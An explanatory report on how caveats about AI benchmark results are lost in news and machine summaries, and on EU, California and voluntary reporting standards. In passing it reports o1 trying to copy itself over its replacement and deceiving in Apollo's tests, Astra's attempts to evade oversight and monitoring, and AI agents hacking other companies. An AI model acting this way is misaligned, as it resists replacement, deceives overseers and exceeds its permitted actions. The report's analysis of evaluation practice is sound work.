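A caveat prevents a wrong conclusion only if people read it, understand it and keep it when they pass the result on. There are few studies of how people read model cards, so the direct evidence about AI is mainly individual cases in which a result can be traced from the developer's page to the news. The experimental evidence comes from other fields, mostly health journalism.

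### Astra's 99.9% in the news

In the opening paragraph of its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". It didn't mention the harness there, although Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's Standard harness. In a footnote on the harness, below the results tables, OpenAI explained that it had changed two settings "to better match real-world performance". The footnote omits the lower score and the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, in the same row, came from a different harness. A reader who understood the footnote could therefore still think the comparison between the two models was fair.

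ARC Prize was clearer in its launch-day post, which the AI critic Gary Marcus reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026): "Astra scores 63% on ARC-AGI-3, 99% via a new provider adapter harness". But the post's next line doesn't mention a harness for its claim that Astra beat human performance on 96% of levels, though ARC Prize's full analysis shows that this figure also came from the Provider Adapter. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize repeated the 96% figure in a quotation for OpenAI's announcement, again without mentioning the harness.

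Some reporters reported the caveat on the first day. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) told VentureBeat's readers that the score came with "an important qualification", because OpenAI named its own harness in its notes and the other models might have run under different configurations.

Other articles left out the harness caveat. 杨 (2026), *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra发布，欢迎来到AGI时代*, a short item on the Chinese site DoNews, gives the 99.9% score in its first sentence and never mentions a harness. The headline of 李 (2026), *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, says that Astra got nearly full marks on an "AGI test" (a test of artificial general intelligence). It also omits ARC Prize's caveat, given when it launched the benchmark, that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

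In the Next Web article *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, Stan (2026) reported that Astra had reached human parity. The caveat in the title is about Astra's attempts to evade oversight. The article correctly stresses that the benchmark is independently run, which helps readers know who did the testing, but it doesn't tell them that the result depended on the harness.

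The Next Web's later correction, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage and follow-up had both omitted the harness, and that the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% "ran widely". In that comparison, Astra's score is nearly 13 times Sol's, whereas with the Standard harness it is about eight times Sol's.

Readers can also give a caveat too much weight, and the article's writer does so here. Astra's score of 62.7% without OpenAI's harness was already very high. The article also contrasts the "assembled system" that scored 99.9% with the model that OpenAI sells, but ChatGPT and Codex retain the model's earlier reasoning too.

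These articles show that the caveat was available on launch day to anyone who read the notes, and that it was still reaching new readers weeks later. On 28 October, EconoTimes (2026) put both scores in the headline of a report on the two test setups. There are too few articles to show how often reporters dropped the caveat.

### Apollo's "escape attempts"

Dropping the caveat made one result about o1 more alarming. In Apollo Research's tests, o1 tried to copy itself over its replacement in 2% of runs when told to pursue its goal strongly, and in none without that instruction. The claim "o1 tried to escape" leaves out this condition. Leaving it out of a claim that o1 secretly altered data would be less misleading, because o1 sometimes did that without the instruction too.

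People were soon discussing the result in these terms. In his mid-December critique of the o1 card, Mowshowitz put "Escape Attempts" in quotation marks in a heading, then postponed the subject because he found the discussion of such findings "reliably very frustrating". One writer's impression doesn't establish how much of the coverage omitted the instruction.

His own one-sentence summary included the conditions, which are short enough to fit into a news report. He wrote that o1 would sometimes scheme, and even try to copy its weights elsewhere, if someone gave it a goal, "ideally emphatically", and scheming could plausibly seem the way to achieve it.

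Apollo told o1 to pursue a goal, and o1 used deception without being told to. It would therefore be the opposite mistake to dismiss the finding as o1 following instructions to deceive.

Mowshowitz also thought METR's results on multi-step tasks were the most important part of the card. They made a less dramatic story than an escape attempt, but they showed more about what the model might soon be able to do.

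### Experiments on caveats in science news

Researchers in health journalism have added caveats to real and experimental texts and measured the effect. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) gave people news reports with and without sentences such as "Further research is needed to validate the results". In three experiments, readers judged the researchers described in a report to be more cautious when it had a caveat, and they found the report just as interesting and easy to understand.

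So readers do notice caveats, but a reader who thinks a researcher sounds cautious may still draw the wrong conclusion about the result. The example is also a general disclaimer that could follow almost any study. A similar sentence in a system card might make the developer look careful without changing what anyone believes about the score.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether caveats survive the step from press release to news story. Nine British press offices, at journals, universities and research funders, let them suggest changes to 312 press releases before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of two changes, both or neither:

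- They matched the strength of the headline and main claims to the evidence. If a study had found only a correlation, for example, the release would say that wine "may" increase cancer risk.
- They added an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect.

Press offices could refuse the suggested changes. The researchers then examined 2,257 resulting news stories without knowing which changes they had suggested for each release. They compared the releases by randomly assigned group and also by what the published versions contained.

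| News stories with | Change suggested vs not suggested (randomised) | Feature present in release vs absent (not randomised) |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% vs 52% | 60% vs 32% |
| Main claims that matched the evidence | 62% vs 60% | 67% vs 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15% vs 10% | 20% vs under 1% |

In the randomised comparison, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. This comparison was weak because the groups ended up with similar releases. Press offices rejected about 40% of the suggested statements, and many releases already had one. About 40% of the releases assigned to receive a statement contained one, compared with 17% of the others. If including a statement in a release raises the chance of one appearing in the news by 20 percentage points, this 23-point gap between the groups would produce a difference of only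 about 5 points in the news, which is roughly what the trial found.

The 20-point effect may still be an overestimate, because it comes from the comparison that wasn't randomised. Press officers who include caveats may work on different kinds of studies or deal with more careful reporters.

Even on that favourable comparison, four out of five stories omitted a statement in the press release. When the release had no such statement, reporters almost never added one. If AI news works the same way, most readers will miss a caveat even if the developer puts it in its announcement, and hardly any will see one that the developer leaves out.

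An earlier study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), found a similar pattern in 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories. The odds of a caveat in the news were more than nine times as high when the press release contained one. Only about 15% of the relevant releases contained a caveat.

Neither study found evidence that caveats put journalists off, though press offices might leave them out because they expect that effect. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, 53% of the releases assigned to receive a statement attracted news coverage, compared with 56% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the study by Sumner and colleagues, 63% of releases with caveats about causation attracted coverage, compared with 47% of those without. Caveats may do more to reduce sharing on social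 media. In a field study of more than 2 million posts about scientific findings, people shared the more uncertain ones less often.

It's not clear how far any of this applies to AI. Unlike a university press office, an AI developer is selling a product as well as promoting research. The technical terms may also be harder. Adams and colleagues note that even students who have taken research design courses struggle to tell which kinds of study support which conclusions. "Responses API harness" probably means less to most readers than "observational study" does, so writers need to explain the consequence of a caveat about a harness, for example that the two scores in the same row aren't directly comparable.

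Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* argues that stock qualifications such as "a single study showed" can still project too much certainty because they don't explain what is uncertain about the science. This is an opinion rather than an experimental finding, but it is consistent with the distinction between specific caveats and general disclaimers.

### Caveats lost in machine summaries

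A system card can be well over a hundred pages long, so many people may ask a chatbot to summarise it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from science and medical journals.

They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding. It can drop a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general. It can change the past tense to the present, so that what happened in a study reads as what generally happens. Or it can turn a finding into a recommendation.

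The first two are easy to make with AI results. For example, "The March checkpoint refused 99% of the test requests" might become "The model refuses harmful requests". The shorter sentence omits the version, the test and the rate, and its present tense turns a test result into a claim about deployment.

Taken together, the models' summaries of abstracts had about twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the abstracts themselves. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of summaries, depending on the model, the texts and the prompt. Machine summaries of clinical articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as summaries that experts had written for the medical service *NEJM Journal Watch*.

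Asking ChatGPT-4o for accuracy made its summaries more likely to contain broad conclusions. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained one. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, 65 of the model's summaries did, and when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did. Summaries from Claude models had much less of this problem and didn't differ significantly from the abstracts, so it isn't inevitable.

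Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict standard that counted a switch to the present tense as overgeneralising even if the evidence supported the broader statement, so 73% is not the share of summaries that were false. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones may be better or worse. Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, which is a reason not to assume the problem has gone away. Researchers could repeat the experiment on system cards by checking whether summaries still state the checkpoint, harness and safeguards used for each score.

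### Disclaimers that protect the developer

A general disclaimer can help the developer even if it doesn't help readers. If a score turns out to be wrong, the developer can point to the sentence saying that figures may vary. If nobody finds a problem, the disclaimer doesn't hurt the developer. Critics object that the developer still uses the same scores to justify a release or promote the product.

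Roon, an OpenAI employee who defended o1, advised people to try the model and "mostly ignore evaluations and such". But OpenAI had used those evaluations to decide that o1 was safe enough to release. If the results are too unreliable to compare o1 with its predecessor, OpenAI needs a further argument for basing a safety rating on them. Mowshowitz wrote that the episode "goes against the whole point of model cards".

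OpenAI's announcement of Astra says that customers can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", and supports this with a test in which Astra never attacked a planted target. The system card warns against reading that result so broadly, but the announcement's paragraph about delegating doesn't include the warning.

OpenAI also changed the announcement after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies for *Fortune* and found five altered metrics. Astra's rate of hallucination, or making false statements, on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. On a mathematics test, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations "have noise within a few percentage points" because results vary with the exact checkpoint,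 scaffold and run.

That is a reasonable description of evaluations in general, but a few percentage points can matter a great deal when the rate is only 4.2%. The change to 2% cut it by more than half. According to The Next Web, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford complained that the system card didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't judge the explanation. If each figure came from a separate run of 100 items, a change of this size could easily be chance, but with 1,000 items per run it probably wouldn't be.

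At least one change had a specific cause. Sol's score on OpenAI's new version of ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't use. A caveat should include this kind of information, which the word "noise" leaves out.

Reuel and Hardy called the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores improve "benchmaxxing". The evidence for deliberate manipulation is mixed. The change to Sol's score cut Astra's lead on the same test from about sevenfold to about threefold, and two of Anthropic's health scores went up. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, said scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. But OpenAI could have avoided much of the suspicion by stating what it had changed and why.

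#### The developer's reply

Developers can reply that release decisions depend on safeguards, monitoring and judgement as well as test scores. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. The company first gave access to a limited set of organisations, and the launch version refuses advanced hacking tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits.

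This is a strong reply when it comes to Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI had already concluded that the model reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so its case for release depended on the safeguards, not on a low score. If better elicitation had raised Astra's hacking scores further, the company would still have needed much the same protections.

The reply works less well for o1. OpenAI rated the model's risk as low for cybersecurity and autonomy, largely because of its test scores. It had moderation and monitoring for misuse in general, but the specific measures it listed were for weapons and persuasion, where it had rated the risk as medium. Mowshowitz thought these safeguards were useful but that none seemed definitive. If the hacking scores understated the model's ability, OpenAI may not have had the safeguards it needed.

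Claims about safeguards also need their own evidence. Part of OpenAI's monitoring depends on reading a model's reasoning, and the company found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company will need to strengthen its ability to monitor such models. OpenAI also wrote that monitoring "cannot replace alignment".

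Developers have to use judgement where tests leave a gap, but outsiders can't assess that judgement unless the developer explains what it was based on. A disclaimer such as "may vary slightly" would be more convincing if the developer also estimated how wrong the score might be and showed that an error of that size wouldn't change its decision.

### Where to put a caveat

None of these experiments compared a caveat in a table with the same caveat in a footnote, so the evidence supports only a rough ranking. The best-supported option is to put the condition in the claim itself. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, headlines were the only part of the news that improved significantly in the randomised comparison, and they improved by only four points. For Astra, ARC Prize's post gave both scores and named the harness in one sentence, so Marcus could reproduce the post without losing the caveat.

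A table can do something similar if the condition has its own column. ARC Prize's results list Astra's scores in two columns, each labelled with a harness, so anyone looking up the score has to choose between them. OpenAI's table has one figure for Astra, marked with a footnote number that is easy to miss or to leave out when copying the score. The difference in coverage is consistent with columns working better than footnotes, but the reporters who gave both scores may have been more careful.

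A scope section has room for a full explanation, but it's much less useful to someone who looks up a single result than to someone who starts at the beginning. Even a thorough reader can miss it, as Mowshowitz did with the note on page 15 of the o1 card, losing several hours of work. According to *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, the press officers interviewed cared whether a caveat was present but not necessarily where it was. Journalists, however, have repeatedly doubted that the public reads whole articles.

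A caveat in a footnote reaches specialists and reporters with time to check. Franzen used OpenAI's notes to qualify the ARC-AGI-3 score, but other reporters gave the score or the claim of human parity without mentioning the harness. A footnote is a reasonable place for a detail that barely changes the result, but not for one that accounts for a 37-point difference, especially when the score is in the opening paragraph.

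A caveat added after publication reaches only people who return to the document or first read it later. OpenAI published its list of o1 checkpoints two weeks after the card, when Mowshowitz had already published his critique. For Astra, reporters received an embargoed draft with a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and Franzen used that figure in an article. OpenAI reported 99.9% in its announcement. Both scores are real and come from different effort settings, but a reader who saw only the article and the announcement could not know this.

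Late corrections are still worth making, because people cite model cards for months or years. They are more useful if they give the old figure and the reason for the change, so that someone who has repeated the old result can tell whether the change matters.

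## Rules and standards for stating version and method

Until 2025, developers largely decided for themselves which caveats to publish. Rules in the EU and California now require developers of the most advanced models to document how they assess severe risks. Consumer protection law can also apply to a misleading test score in an advertisement. Voluntary standards are more specific than any of these laws about how to report a model's version and the test method.

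### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to give developers a way to show that they comply.

A developer can decline to sign the Code but must then show compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on testing. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk obligations, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's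 *Safety & Security Chapter*.

#### What a Model Report contains

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. It must include:

- the versions of the model that are or will be available, and how their risks and safeguards differ
- the system prompt
- all evaluation results that bear on the systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation methods
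- how the scores compare across model versions and test settings, and with human scores where that makes sense
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The AI Office can use the samples to look for problems that a score doesn't show, such as the tool-use errors METR found in o1's failed runs. Five samples would reveal only common problems, but the AI Office can ask for more.

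The developer must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable, and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that explanation. Its decision must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been. This partly addresses Mowshowitz's objection to the o1 card, that a lower bound on a model's ability can't show that the model is safe. However, the Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be, which is the hard part to decide.

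The developer's elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could do, and it must also match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent tools and scaffolding. Evaluations need "external validity", meaning that their results are a reasonable proxy for behaviour outside the test. One way to demonstrate external validity is to document how the test environment differs from the real world, as a specific caveat does.

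The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, and outside evaluators must also have adequate time. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, far less than that guideline, though OpenAI may not have relied on Apollo's tests to satisfy the Code.

The Code does not explicitly require developers to name the checkpoint behind each score. It defines "model" to include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. If OpenAI released o1 under these rules, it would have to describe the release version and how it ran its tests, but it might still be able to leave unclear which checkpoint produced which score.

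#### When a changed model needs an updated report

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation for each answer and changes in how people use the model. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before users get the changed model.

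The list includes extra computation, so it bears on the dispute over OpenAI's pro modes. A developer could still decide that the extra computation doesn't materially affect its case and that no update is needed. It would then be relying on the same sort of proxy argument that OpenAI used for GPT-5's pro mode.

For its most capable models, a signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Each update needs a version number, a date and a change log that explains why the developer made the changes.

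These duties cover only systemic risks. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users would require a new report only if the developer treated flattery as a systemic risk. That's possible, since public mental health is among the areas developers must consider, but flattery isn't one of the four risks every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

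#### When a developer can rely on a similar model

A signatory can skip some of the work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The new model has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant benchmarks. The developer can disregard negligible errors and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
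3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as in the model's behaviour, tools or safeguards, that is likely to raise the risk materially.

A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, it doesn't need six-monthly updates either.

The second condition is stricter than a comparison of overall capability. To use Mythos 5.1 as the reference model for Claude Haiku 5.5's biological risk, Anthropic would have to show that Haiku's better result on part of the RNA test was too minor to matter.

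The Code also limits the problem of small changes adding up. A reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, so a developer apparently can't compare each model with a predecessor that itself skipped part of the assessment. But the Code makes an exception for models that were on the market before it was published in July 2025. OpenAI could in principle use o1 as a reference model, even though the company never ran its main tests of dangerous capabilities on the released version. This matters little in practice, because few new models that are advanced enough to need a Model Report would score as low as o1.

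#### Who sees the report and who enforces the rules

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Journalists therefore still depend on the system card to learn which harness produced a score.

The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the developer must give its reasons for considering the risks acceptable but does not have to describe its evaluations in detail. The model could therefore be public for three weeks before even the Office learns how the developer tested it.

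The Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules did, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first prominent cases concern what AI agents did, not what developers wrote about them. The AI Office began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents. Some argue that it exempts research and testing. That argument would be harder to use against the duty to write a Model Report, because the duty applies when a developer puts a model on the market.

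On 6 December, the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those cases may not show how the Commission would treat a report that did not state which model version was tested.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

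A developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (law quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report can be part of a system card.

Every report must give basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

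The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so it's debatable whether a change the size of OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol would count. That update kept the model's name but changed its behaviour enough to alter some safety scores. The law also has no explicit requirement to state the checkpoint, the harness or the number of attempts. A California State Assembly legislative analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

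SB 53 may affect caveats more through its ban on false statements. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

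Suppose a developer tests a weak checkpoint, releases a stronger one and announces that "the model" poses little risk of helping with cyberattacks. The announcement could be misleading if the difference between the checkpoints is large enough to matter. Naming the tested checkpoint would help the developer defend itself and let readers know which version the results apply to. Stating that results "may vary slightly" would be a weaker defence if the developer knew that the variation was large.

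### An advertised hallucination rate

Older laws against deceptive advertising can apply to claims about accuracy, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data.

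Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Pieces denied breaking the law and stood by its rate. It paid no penalty, and no court ruled on the allegations.

The five-year settlement requires Pieces either to explain clearly what any advertised metric means and how the company calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. Pieces must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and ways of using it that could harm patients.

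Both required explanations matter for a rate this low. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination to support a claim of less than one per 100,000. If its reviewers caught only half of these errors, it would need about 600,000. The definition of "severe" could change the rate just as much, since a narrow enough definition would exclude nearly every mistake.

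The settlement binds only Pieces, and its rule on metrics doesn't specifically mention the product's version. A company could follow the same rule and still advertise a rate from an older version, although a separate ban on misrepresenting accuracy might prohibit that. But Texas used an ordinary consumer protection law, so developers that don't build frontier models could also face a case like this.

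### STREAM and the NIST guidance

The most detailed requirements come from a standard that nobody has to follow. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies and elsewhere. A card can satisfy each criterion fully, partially or not at all. These are the criteria closest to the question of version and method:

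| Subject | For partial credit, the card states | For full credit, it also includes |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether any tested version was identical to the released one, and how complete its safeguards were | An estimate of the difference in capability, if the testers used only other versions |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were on, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they didn't |
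| Elicitation | The prompting, sampling, tools and scaffolding, in brief | Much more detail, including limits on time or output |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Other conditions | Results from important variations of the test, or a statement that there were none | Clearly labelled figures, or the reason for not testing variations |

The developer must label every evaluation with the model version it used, which OpenAI failed to do in the o1 card. Information published elsewhere, such as in a benchmark's original paper, doesn't count.

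McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards. They point out that removing safety training can make a model perform worse, so the version without it doesn't always give the highest estimate of what the model can do. In two of OpenAI's tests of chemical and biological knowledge, the version with safety training scored higher.

Under the version criterion, the estimate of the difference in capability can be a brief description in words. OpenAI's remark about o1's improved instruction following might nearly qualify, even though it included no numbers.

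The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been writing guidance on benchmark tests in general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and aimed mainly at the technical staff who run evaluations.

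A companion document, AI 800-3, covers uncertainty. NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a statistical method that can account for differences in difficulty between questions. It found that the method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

In July, an international network of government AI evaluation bodies published a best-practice document that does not cover interpreting results or testing safeguards and agents (NAAIMES, 2026). It notes that agent tests raise further questions about scaffolding and the test environment, and refers readers to NIST's AI 800-2 and other guidance. An evaluator could therefore follow the document and still have no guidance on what a score implies about deployment.

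### How much developers report

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three cards from spring 2025, which were published before the standard existed. They chose cards that were among the most detailed at the time. The table shows how many applicable criteria each card met at least partially for a single evaluation.

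| Card | Criteria met at least partially |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 on one test of laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 on long-form biology questions |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any evaluation |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any evaluation |

None of the cards fully described its elicitation or gave an example question, and none stated what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. But for 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one card met the criterion at least partially, so developers could improve a lot by copying each other.

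All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and some of their grading was subjective, although they invited the companies to challenge it. They thought cards were becoming more detailed over time. Three cards from a few months of 2025 can't show how well the much longer cards of 2026 would do.

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities published that December, covers more companies but has less information about testing. It scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

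The fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed less, because the researchers had introduced new indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Comparing scores from two versions of a benchmark raises the same problem. Companies were especially secretive about how people used their models after release and what effects this had, and readers need that information to draw conclusions about deployment from a test result.

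### Whether more detail helps readers

Cards are already long, and critics can reasonably object that detailed rules will make them longer without helping anyone draw better conclusions. A developer could list pages of sampling settings without saying whether a score applies to the product. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a card can meet their standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Neither their work nor the comparison of three cards tested whether readers understood the results better.

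Outsiders can't check a result if they don't know the version and method. For example, OpenAI reported in the o3 card that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, which suggests that o3 had made no progress. OpenAI also stated that the models had to choose one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify all the correct answers. With that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

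Because OpenAI had stated the format, Reed and colleagues could see that the tie likely arose because the easier format no longer distinguished between strong models. Without that detail, they would have had two conflicting results and little idea why they differed. But OpenAI hadn't explained how the format might affect the scores, and without that explanation, most readers who weren't specialists would probably have concluded that o3 was no better.

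The objection is stronger against some requirements than others. Naming the checkpoint beside each score takes a few words, and many of STREAM's criteria need only a few sentences. A full account of the prompts, tools and failed runs takes far more space and is useful mainly to people who might repeat the test. That material could go in an appendix, or to a regulator if publishing it would help attackers. STREAM allows developers to withhold sensitive details if an independent organisation sees them and publicly confirms that the work was sound.

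Giving the details only to a regulator works if the regulator has enough skilled people to read them. When they published the EU's safety chapter, its drafters supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that its staff were already busy with urgent deadlines.
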